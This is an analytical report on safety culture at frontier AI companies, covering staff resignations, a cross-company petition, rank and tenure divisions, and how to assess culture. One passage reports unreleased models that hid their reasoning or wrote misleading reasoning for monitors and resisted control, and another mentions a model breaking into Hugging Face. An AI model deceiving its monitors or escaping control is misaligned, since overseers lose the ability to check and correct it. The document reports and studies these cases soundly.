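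The number of public complaints is a poor guide to opinion inside a company, just as the number of early reports misled managers at the car company. If five members of a 40-person safety team resign and call the company's launches reckless, the other 35 may be content, or most of them may agree with those who left but keep quiet because they need the job or hope to change things from within.

The record is better supported where it describes actions rather than anyone's state of mind. OpenAI promised a team computing power and then dissolved the team. It also moved safety under research and shelved a model, and Brockman dropped his planned donation. These decisions show that the company's priorities were in dispute and that different people won at different times. They don't show how much a typical product manager and a typical safety researcher differ, because the accounts contain almost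 nothing from product managers.

These accounts also describe mainly one company. Curi mentions that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and that employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed letters at important moments in the companies' dealings with the government. The signatures do not show whether colleagues in sales would have signed too. None of these accounts describes the teams at Meta or xAI. To compare functions, a researcher would have to put the same questions to people in research, product, policy and safety teams at several companies, including people who have never thought of resigning.

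## Divisions at AI companies that cut across departments

Views about danger at AI companies don't always follow department lines. Jacob Coxon, who said AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had worked on making models more capable at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. The company's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him but stayed. Employees may also divide by rank, when they joined, what they believe about AI risk, or whether they belong to a research community that spans several employers.

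### A petition with signers from every function

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than people learn to control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to back joint work by several countries on technical and political ways to control the speed of progress. They wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

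The statement's website lists 1,171 signers, and the programmer Simon Willison reports that the number later passed 1,300. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that compares the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

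| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure for Google is probably too high because the headcount seems to cover only its AI staff, while some signers work elsewhere in the company, such as its cloud business. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and about 0.1 percent of them signed.

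Sorting the signers by job is harder. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list when it had 1,134 signers, including 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134, 267 were anonymous. Many others gave only their employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe someone in research, product or safety. The more informative titles come from all four functions and from others.

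| Function | Examples of job titles on the list |
|---|---|
| Research | Chief research officer and pretraining staff (OpenAI), research scientists (Google, Meta) |
| Product | Head of Claude Code, a coding tool (Anthropic), product managers (Google, Meta) |
| Policy | Head of public benefit (Anthropic), head of strategic futures (OpenAI) |
| Safety | Head of safety (OpenAI), director of alignment and risk (Meta) |
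| Other | Recruiter and account executive (Anthropic), labor economist (OpenAI) |

So people outside safety teams also supported the petition. Safety staff may still have been much more likely to sign than sales staff, but comparing their signing rates requires knowing how many people each function employs.

### Why the signers are not a sample

A petition records only the people who agree, so support for the statement among Anthropic's employees could be anywhere from 9.8 percent to nearly 100 percent. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, missed the announcement, or disliked signing petitions. Mowshowitz also thinks the organizers concentrated on well-known people, who signed at a much higher rate than other employees.

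Signing also took less courage at some companies than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opposing view on the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports. Meta's 62 signatures may therefore be better evidence of personal conviction than many of Anthropic's 546.

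The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Another OpenAI signer was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences.

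Mowshowitz regards the broad wording as deliberate and sensible, since it let people sign without accepting a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, objected to it because he suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like recent hacking incidents, while many signers meant the end of humanity. Vague wording can help people act together, but it also makes their signatures poor evidence that they share a norm.

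### Executives and staff

There is some evidence of a division by rank, with lower-ranking employees more worried about risks than executives are. Multiple employees of frontier companies said in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety when deciding whether to release the most powerful models.

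In public, however, many executives describe the danger in much the same terms as their staff. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development. When Coxon resigned, Amodei said he agreed with him "much more than I disagree", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

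The disagreement between ranks may therefore be about how much to give up for safety. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he says he was gradually disturbed by how strong a reason the company needed before it would risk falling behind its competitors. Its leaders were at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to favor progress toward AI that improves itself. Zarkesh also objects that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

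But he credits the company with some real sacrifices. It delayed its next large training run, moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, and brought outside evaluators into the company. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's actual decisions have been mixed.

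Schein expected financial pressures to give chief executives a similar outlook in every company. But Zuckerberg and Amodei are both chief executives and took opposite sides on the petition, so rank explains only part of the disagreement.

### Early and later employees at Anthropic

Anthropic is the obvious place to look for a division between early and later employees, because it began as a small group with an unusual concern about AI safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a *Fortune* article (Nolan, 2026), reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Its members came to rank AI among the world's most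 neglected dangers.

Recruitment reflected these values. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in a junior role in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his shares to charity, and added that all the founders had done so. The question would probably have deterred candidates who found it absurd.

By November 2026, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and had gone public. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying at the stock market launch that an obsession with safety had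 been part of Anthropic's "DNA from the start". Vendrov now describes Anthropic as a massive organization with many silos and secrets, and admits he has little idea what happens there.

Fast growth can make both sides feel they are right. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 80 of them from the safety community, and then hires 4,900 more, 490 of them from that community. Their number rises from 80 to 570, but their share of the staff falls from 80 percent to about 11 percent. An executive can truthfully say that the company employs more of them than ever, while an early employee sees mostly strangers with other interests.

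Growth can also make departments appear to differ. Suppose 80 percent of a company's early employees would delay a doubtful release, compared with 30 percent of later ones, whatever their department. If the safety team has 40 early employees and 10 later ones, 70 percent of it would favor delay. If the product team has 10 early employees and 140 later ones, only 33 percent would. A survey comparing the two teams would show a large gap, even though the gap came from when employees joined and not from their department.

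The known critics did not all join at the same time, however. Vendrov arrived in 2022 and Zarkesh in October 2024. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. If Anthropic follows the common practice of making new employees wait a year, he had been there for only about ten months. New recruits can also come from the old community. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, as he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His background is a better guide to his concerns than his start date.

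### The same fear, different conclusions

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps improving itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also complained that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

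Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Other colleagues agreed in private. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report on messages in an internal group chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had only made public "what we've all been saying", and another was glad that he had. We don't know who was in the chat, so "all" may mean a few dozen people with similar views.

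Coxon and Hubinger had signed the petition in July, as had Amodei. The table shows what they and Zarkesh concluded from broadly similar worries.

| Person | Job at Anthropic | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher | He left the industry |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Leader of a research infrastructure team | He left, and urged the company to trust its competitors more |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science | He stayed, and publicly admitted that the company has no plan yet |
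| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | He wants a slower pace but thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable |

Based on the organization chart, one would have expected the head of alignment science to be the one who resigned. Four people are too few to show a pattern, but their cases show that someone's estimate of the danger does not determine what they think the company should do. Predicting that would also require knowing what they expect competitors to do and whether they think a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

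A dispute over unreleased models raised the same problem in November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had built models far more powerful than any they had released. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or perhaps impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

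Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies, which would prevent outsiders from misusing them but would not help if a model escaped its developers' control. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An employee could therefore oppose releasing a model, support using it internally, and be unsure about training the next one.

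Mills does not report how many people held each position or what their jobs were. The safety researchers might have favored a halt and the product managers a release, or each department might have been divided. The report is good evidence that employees disagreed, but it cannot show which groups took which side.

### Disagreement among safety specialists

AI safety specialists also disagree among themselves. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is doing its best. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Both men have worked on safety at a frontier company, so their job function cannot explain the difference.

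In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes such verdicts to how hard people expect the problem to be. If careful work by people who care about safety is enough, Anthropic looks like the best company to do it. If the problem goes well beyond what Anthropic's methods can solve, working carefully makes little difference and the company's speed makes things worse.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) shows how the same question divides people who all want to slow down. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risk very small without much help from other countries. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an American slowdown would not provide enough time. He therefore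 wants a pause now, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. His case would be much weaker if researchers needed only a year or two to learn how to align superintelligence.

Members of a safety department might report the same test failures and write the same safeguards but disagree about whether to train the next model. A survey limited to reporting and safeguards would not show this disagreement.

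### A research community that spans employers

Some specialists value the opinions of peers at other companies as much as those of their own coworkers. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over its priorities, appears on the petition as an Anthropic employee. According to Egypt Independent, about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described encrypted chats and private dinners where AI workers organized efforts to raise awareness of the risks. Some wanted to ask their executives for a pause.

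The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had careers of this kind. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, describes their earlier work at Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a paper with researchers from across the industry on how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which the petition then made popular. By the time they wrote the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition.

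OpenAI had said of the dismissals that an investigation confirmed breaches of its policies. In the letter, the three deny leaking to the press and say that they followed the company's norms at the time. Two of them had worked closely with outside organizations, one while investigating how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face and the other on an agreement between companies. They argue that such contact was part of the job and that senior colleagues supported it.

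Outsiders can't judge the dispute from the letter alone, but it illustrates the divided position of an occupational community. A safety researcher may see an outside evaluator as a colleague to share a worrying result with, while a security officer at the same company may see the evaluator as a stranger. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside evaluators. A written rule would help even if the two groups kept seeing evaluators differently.

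### Companies, universities and who chooses to join

Not all AI researchers belong to this community. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. The rest worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

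Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said colleagues regularly discussed the subject, and one said leaders raised it themselves. University researchers described a culture that rewards criticism. One said anyone who brought up an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might seem "a bit of a crackpot".

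One explanation participants gave for this gap is that people inside the companies have watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, so they doubt the next claim that progress will stop. Skeptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Participants at the companies also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there.

If the last explanation is right and people arrive with their beliefs, as the attraction-selection-attrition model predicts, a company's training and leadership may have done little to produce them. The company could then change its culture faster by hiring different people than by giving speeches. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people before they join a company and a year later. If their views hardly change, selection is probably the main cause.

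Participants' affiliations did not fully explain their views. One company researcher compared self-improving AI to an event horizon beyond which he could see nothing, while another expected gradual change. Participants were also divided over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One supporter of transparency rules worried that a precise limit would, over time, stop matching the danger it was meant to prevent, and another participant feared that early limits would block useful work.

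The study is limited because Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited partly through personal contacts and had one researcher develop the categories for the answers. All seven current company employees were research scientists, so the study cannot compare them with staff in other functions, such as product or policy. It does support the idea of a division between companies and universities.

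### Which view fits which facts

The differentiation view fits the contrast between companies and universities best, because the two groups have different incentives, rarely share a workplace and know that they disagree. It also fits some of the complaints about executives. The evidence for a split between early and later employees at Anthropic is weaker because it comes from the impressions of a few people, none of whom compared the two groups directly.

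The fragmentation view fits what happened when the issue changed from how dangerous AI is to what to do about it. Two petitions from 2026 are another small test. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to keep limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they wanted employees at rival companies to know one another's positions. Early on, more than 160 signers of the February petition came from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. The July petition had 330 signers from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

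The change suggests that the two issues mobilized different people, but the organizers may just have known more people at one company in February and at the other in July. Comparing the named signers would show how many of them signed both petitions, though it would miss anyone who signed anonymously. If nearly everyone who signed one petition also signed the other, the signers would be a stable group of activists rather than a new coalition for each issue.

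The integration view has some support at Anthropic. The chief executive, the head of alignment science, a pretraining researcher and a recruiter signed the same warning. But hundreds of people at OpenAI signed it too, so the warning does not distinguish Anthropic's culture from the industry's. A more likely distinguishing feature is the belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors. Coxon said the company was racing because it saw itself as the only responsible one (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Zarkesh describes a similar belief and says he did not realize how much it had shaped his reasoning until he left.

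He also says the belief is hard to question because people who have built their identity around doing good find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and because thinking better of a competitor makes their own haste harder to justify. The belief resembles what Schein called a basic assumption, and the confidence among staff at BP's Cherry Point refinery that they knew best. Two former employees cannot prove that thousands of people hold the belief, and Zarkesh wrote after Coxon's criticism was already famous. But if most of the company holds it, research, product, policy and safety staff could all accept the same reason not to delay a model, and comparing their departments would not reveal the shared belief.

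## Whether a company-wide safety culture assessment is meaningful

Several organizations grade whole AI companies on safety. They rely mostly on documents, so a company can earn a good grade for its promises while its teams disagree about how to treat an unclear test result.

### What present assessments examine

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying catastrophic risks and keeping them at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for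 Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

Three of the criteria concern culture.

| Criterion | Some high scores | Some low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stated commitment to managing risk ("tone from the top") | Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon (50%) | Google DeepMind and Meta (10%) |
| Risk culture in daily work | NVIDIA (75%), Anthropic and xAI (50%) | Eight of the twelve companies (10% or lower) |
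| Freedom to speak up | Anthropic and G42 (90%), Microsoft and xAI (75%) | OpenAI (25%) |

NVIDIA's 75 percent and Google DeepMind's 10 percent are scores on different criteria, so they can't be compared directly. NVIDIA promised to make risk awareness part of the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, to interview engineering teams about early signs of risk, and to hold regular safety drills. Google DeepMind lost marks on leadership because it described its framework as a complement to Google's other responsibility practices and made no substantial commitments in it.

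The graders assessed only the published frameworks, so they did not check whether NVIDIA held the drills or what Google DeepMind's leaders told their staff. They acknowledge that this could underrate a company that works carefully but documents little, and overrate one that breaks its promises. For example, xAI scored between 50 and 75 percent on all three culture criteria. But it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, after committing in its framework to share such results.

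A score can also depend on a small part of what most people would call culture. Anthropic got its 50 percent for risk culture because it promised regular mandatory training in information security. Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because they are based on its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The study discloses this and gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's scores are too generous.

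Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks them to go beyond written promises by promoting a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. In its examples of such a culture, leaders explain the company's framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and those who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased. The examples also include employees saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so, and the company acting on the reports it receives.

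The last two examples would produce evidence about practice, but they are only examples, so a company can choose others. The Code also does not call for survey results by department, so a company could report that 80 percent of its staff feel free to raise concerns without mentioning that only 40 percent of its security staff do.

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gives companies letter grades. A 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It counted policies for protecting whistleblowers under governance but had no domain for culture.

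These assessments can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework above Google DeepMind's (21 percent to 20 percent), mainly because Meta made more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind higher, as did AI Lab Watch, which gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other two assessments also considered evidence such as safety research. All three rankings could be accurate, but none measures which company's employees would take a warning more seriously.

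### Reasons to rate the whole company

The law usually holds the company responsible, not one of its departments. Companies sign the EU Code, and California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer's promises therefore needs a judgment about the company as a whole.

Top managers also make release decisions for the whole company. If a chief executive can launch a model over the objections of several teams, as some accounts say happened with OpenAI's o1, the executive's priorities may matter more than the average employee's. An assessor can examine that power without assuming that employees agree with one another. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve frameworks set out reasonably clear procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But eight companies scored zero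 for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits of their risk management.

Outsiders need to compare companies, even imperfectly. A government with twenty inspectors has to decide where to send them, and a safety researcher with two job offers has to choose one. Public grades may also encourage companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. A grade can also draw attention to a commitment one company has made, which makes it harder for competitors to call the commitment impractical.

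Another argument comes from engineering, where safety research has long found that a system can fail even when every part works as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to AI. Teams can fail in the same way. A safety team may write accurate reports and a product team may read every report it receives, but if the reports go to a mailbox the product team doesn't use, the warnings are lost. Studying either team alone would not reveal the problem.

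This is a good reason to study the whole company, but not to average its teams' scores, because the average doesn't measure what happens between teams. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, also chose to assess whole companies, though for the risk of losing control of AI systems rather than for safety culture. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess this risk "for each company as an entity" and combine the results into assessments of the industry.

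### What an average hides

An average gives each employee equal weight, but some employees can do much more than others to prevent a disaster. Consider two AI companies with 1,000 employees each. At the first, 980 people average 4.2 on a five-point safety climate survey, and the 20 people who control the models' access to the internet average 2.0, so the company averages about 4.16. At the second, every team averages 4.1. The first company would rank higher, even though its team best placed to stop a model from escaping has the worst climate.

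SaferAI's scores show the same problem with documents. NVIDIA and xAI both scored 16 percent overall, but xAI scored 22 percent for how it would identify risks and 5 percent for how it would reduce them, while NVIDIA scored 14 percent on both. A reader who saw only the overall scores would not know that xAI had written almost nothing about reducing risks, one of the four subjects.

Reporting the lowest team score would create a different problem, because a team can score lowest by chance. Suppose a company has 50 equally careful teams of ten people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. The lowest team average would typically be about half a point below the company's. An assessor should therefore investigate a low score before concluding that the team is careless. Instead of reporting the lowest score, the assessor could weight teams by how much harm they could prevent,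 but executives and their critics would probably choose different weights.

Rating companies on safety culture can also change how employees answer surveys. If a government awarded contracts to companies with good safety cultures, managers would have a reason to coach employees before a survey. Kroll and colleagues warn of organizations that follow risk management procedures for their own sake. They also describe an American health care program that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not realize that their choice of measure would cause it. Measuring how careful companies are by their written promises could similarly underrate those that write little down.

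A single grade makes most sense for things that apply to the whole company, such as its published commitments and its rules about who can stop a release. A company-wide assessment of culture can also be useful, but it should report how teams differ and whether warnings from one team reach others.

### The survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

An accident on Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform off Norway, is a warning about relying on survey scores. In 2004 its operator, Statoil, lost control of a well while preparing to reuse it for new drilling. Gas surrounded the platform but did not catch fire. The crew shut down production and the main power, and helicopters took most people to nearby platforms (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). The roughly 35 who stayed broke several safety rules, including by turning the main power back on, so they could mix heavy drilling mud and pump it into the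 well. They regained control after several attempts.

Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared that survey with two investigations into the blowout. Employees' answers had suggested a good safety culture, but investigators found that people had failed to follow procedures and had assessed the risks poorly.

The case shows that a good survey result does not rule out serious trouble. A high score would not be enough evidence that an AI company can safely train a more dangerous model.

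It does not prove that surveys are useless. Suppose half of all platforms have good survey scores and half have poor ones, and the yearly chance of a blowout is 1 percent for the first group and 3 percent for the second. Platforms with poor scores are then three times as likely to have a blowout, and a regulator would be right to inspect them first. But a quarter of all blowouts would still happen on platforms with good scores. To find out whether surveys predict blowouts, a researcher would have to compare many platforms, including some that never had a blowout.

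The investigators also knew that the well had failed, so they looked for faults in how people had planned and carried out the work. They might have found similar faults on a platform where nothing had gone wrong. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, warns that blaming a "poor" culture may end the search for causes too early. It adds that such findings may have led companies to concentrate on enforcing rules. Snorre Alpha alone would be a poor reason for that focus, since the crew broke rules to save the platform.

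The survey and the investigations may also have described different things. A year or so had passed, so the culture may have changed. Or most people on the platform may have worked carefully, while the weaknesses lay in the planning of one well. In that case, pooling everyone's answers would have hidden the group that mattered. Separate results for the people who planned and ran drilling operations might have given a warning, unless they too believed they were being careful.

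Another Norwegian case avoids the problem of hindsight. In 2010 the country's rail administration assessed its safety culture with a questionnaire and interviews, and the two methods produced different results. Rolfsen (2017) concludes in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* that questionnaires alone are not enough. Neither method is automatically right when they disagree, but an assessor can use the disagreement to decide where to look further.

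### A better design

#### Sampling by function, rank and length of service

A simple random sample would include too few people from small departments. If 100 of a company's 5,000 employees work on policy, a sample of 250 would include only about five of them. An assessor could instead choose 60 people each from research, product, policy and safety, then weight the results by department size to calculate figures for the whole company. Security and infrastructure staff may need a group of their own, because they can prevent serious accidents but don't fit neatly into any of those four.

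Each group of 60 should include junior and senior people, and both early and recent employees. Otherwise the assessor might mistake a difference between generations for one between departments. With 60 replies from each function, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The survey would still detect a gap as large as the one between nurses and physicians in Houston.

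The assessor should choose participants from the payroll, since managers might nominate people who agree with them. The assessor should also contact people who resigned in the past year, since the most worried employees may be among them.

#### Publishing the spread

For each important question, the published report should give each function's average, spread of answers and response rate. Readers can then use the statistics r_wg and ICC(1) to judge whether the company resembles the united, divided or scattered example. They might learn that 80 percent of safety staff and 35 percent of product staff would delay a release over an unclear test, which is much more useful than a company average of 3.4.

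Publishing results for very small groups could reveal what individuals said. If a company has four senior policy employees and three of them criticize the chief executive, colleagues could probably guess which three. The assessor should combine such groups with others before publishing, and tell employees in advance the minimum size of a published group.

#### Asking about specific decisions

Employees can easily answer broad questions about safety with the company's slogans. A staff survey at Anthropic suggests that broad questions on another subject also produce weak answers. Anthropic had used the survey to support a conclusion about the risks of automating its research, but METR (2026) reviewed it and thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, imprecise questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated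 answers to such surveys.

An assessor could ask instead about the most recent release: "Did you know of a result that you thought should delay it? Who did you tell, and what did they do?" Someone who says that safety always comes first may also recall that nobody replied when she reported such a result. People may misremember, but the assessor can compare their answers with messages and meeting notes.

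Hypothetical cases can make the functions easier to compare. The assessor could describe the unclear cyberattack test to everyone, ask how many days of delay it would justify, and then ask each person to guess how people in the other functions answered. The guesses matter because the case for a shared priority rested partly on people's need to predict how others will treat a warning.

Suppose safety staff would wait ten days for another test and product staff would wait seven, but safety staff believe product staff would refuse to wait at all. The teams nearly agree without knowing it, and telling them so could encourage safety staff to report doubts earlier. If product staff really would refuse, someone with authority has to decide how much delay to allow.

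#### Following one warning from team to team

Tracing what happened to a real warning might be the most informative part of the assessment. Kroll and colleagues cite the *Challenger* disaster as a standard example of a failure to bring knowledge together. A survey of attitudes would not have shown where the knowledge got lost.

At an AI company, the assessor would begin with the person who first noticed the problem and find the earliest written record of it. At each later step, the assessor would ask:

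- Who received the warning, and when?
- What did the sender leave out or change?
- What did the recipient think it meant?
- Who decided what to do, and did that person explain the decision to whoever raised the concern?

The assessor should choose which warnings to examine, because the company would probably choose ones that it handled well. The assessor could select several at random from test logs, incident reports and confidential complaints, including some that turned out to be false alarms, since a company that handles those carelessly may treat the next real warning the same way.

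Logs contain only the warnings that someone recorded, so the assessor should also pick a few past release decisions and ask the engineers involved what worried them at the time. If three engineers remember the same fault but there is no record of it, the problem was that nobody reported it.

Tracing a few warnings cannot show that warnings rarely get lost. If an assessor follows 12 randomly chosen warnings and all of them reach a decision-maker, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 22 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But one lost warning can show exactly where a procedure failed. The company could also run drills with invented warnings, as long as it tells staff that it runs them, because employees who discover a secret drill may trust the next real warning less.

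### How the nuclear industry combines methods

The nuclear industry has long accepted that no single method is enough to assess safety culture. The IAEA's 2016 guide to self-assessment recommends five, which would also be useful at AI companies.

| Method | What it could reveal at an AI company | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | Who may stop a release, and whether anyone ever has | Whether people follow the written rules |
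| Questionnaires | How answers differ by function, rank and length of service | Assumptions that the authors never thought to ask about |
| Interviews | Why someone passed on a warning or kept it back | Habits that people no longer notice |
| Focus groups | Which claims colleagues accept at once and which start an argument | Opinions that people hide from their colleagues |
| Observation | Who speaks at a release meeting, and whom others interrupt | Decisions that people make in private messages |

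Observation can reveal assumptions that nobody would report in a survey. A researcher on Silbey's team was in the room when the biologists at Eastern laughed at the idea of refusing the new safety system, and the team learned something from that about what the biologists took for granted. A focus group might produce such a moment too, but it should not mix junior employees with the managers who decide their promotions.

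The guide also has assessors work out what the organization's culture is like before they compare it with the standard they think it should meet. If they start with the standard, they may record only whether each item is present. They could then note that an AI company has a hotline, a risk committee and annual training, but miss a widespread belief that engineers can fix any fault after release.

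AI companies are harder to observe than nuclear plants in some ways. A visitor to a plant can watch a crew isolate a pump, but much of the work at an AI company takes place on screens. Teams and procedures may also change between assessments. However, employees at AI companies leave far more written records, which makes warnings easier to trace. The assessor would need permission to read these records and strict rules about private messages.

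A good assessment does not guarantee a good remedy. Norway's rail administration worked hard to improve after its 2010 assessment, but according to Rolfsen, a follow-up in 2011 suggested that these efforts had the same kinds of organizational weaknesses they were meant to correct. An AI company that tends to rush might likewise introduce a new reporting system before asking why employees had ignored the old one. Assessors should return after a year to find out what changed.

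### What access allows and what redaction removes

In 2026, METR studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and its work showed how much an outside team can learn inside a frontier AI company. The conditions METR worked under are the best available guide to what a safety culture assessor could expect, though its findings are not evidence about safety culture.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed staff surveys and the performance of unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although the estimate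 was very uncertain.

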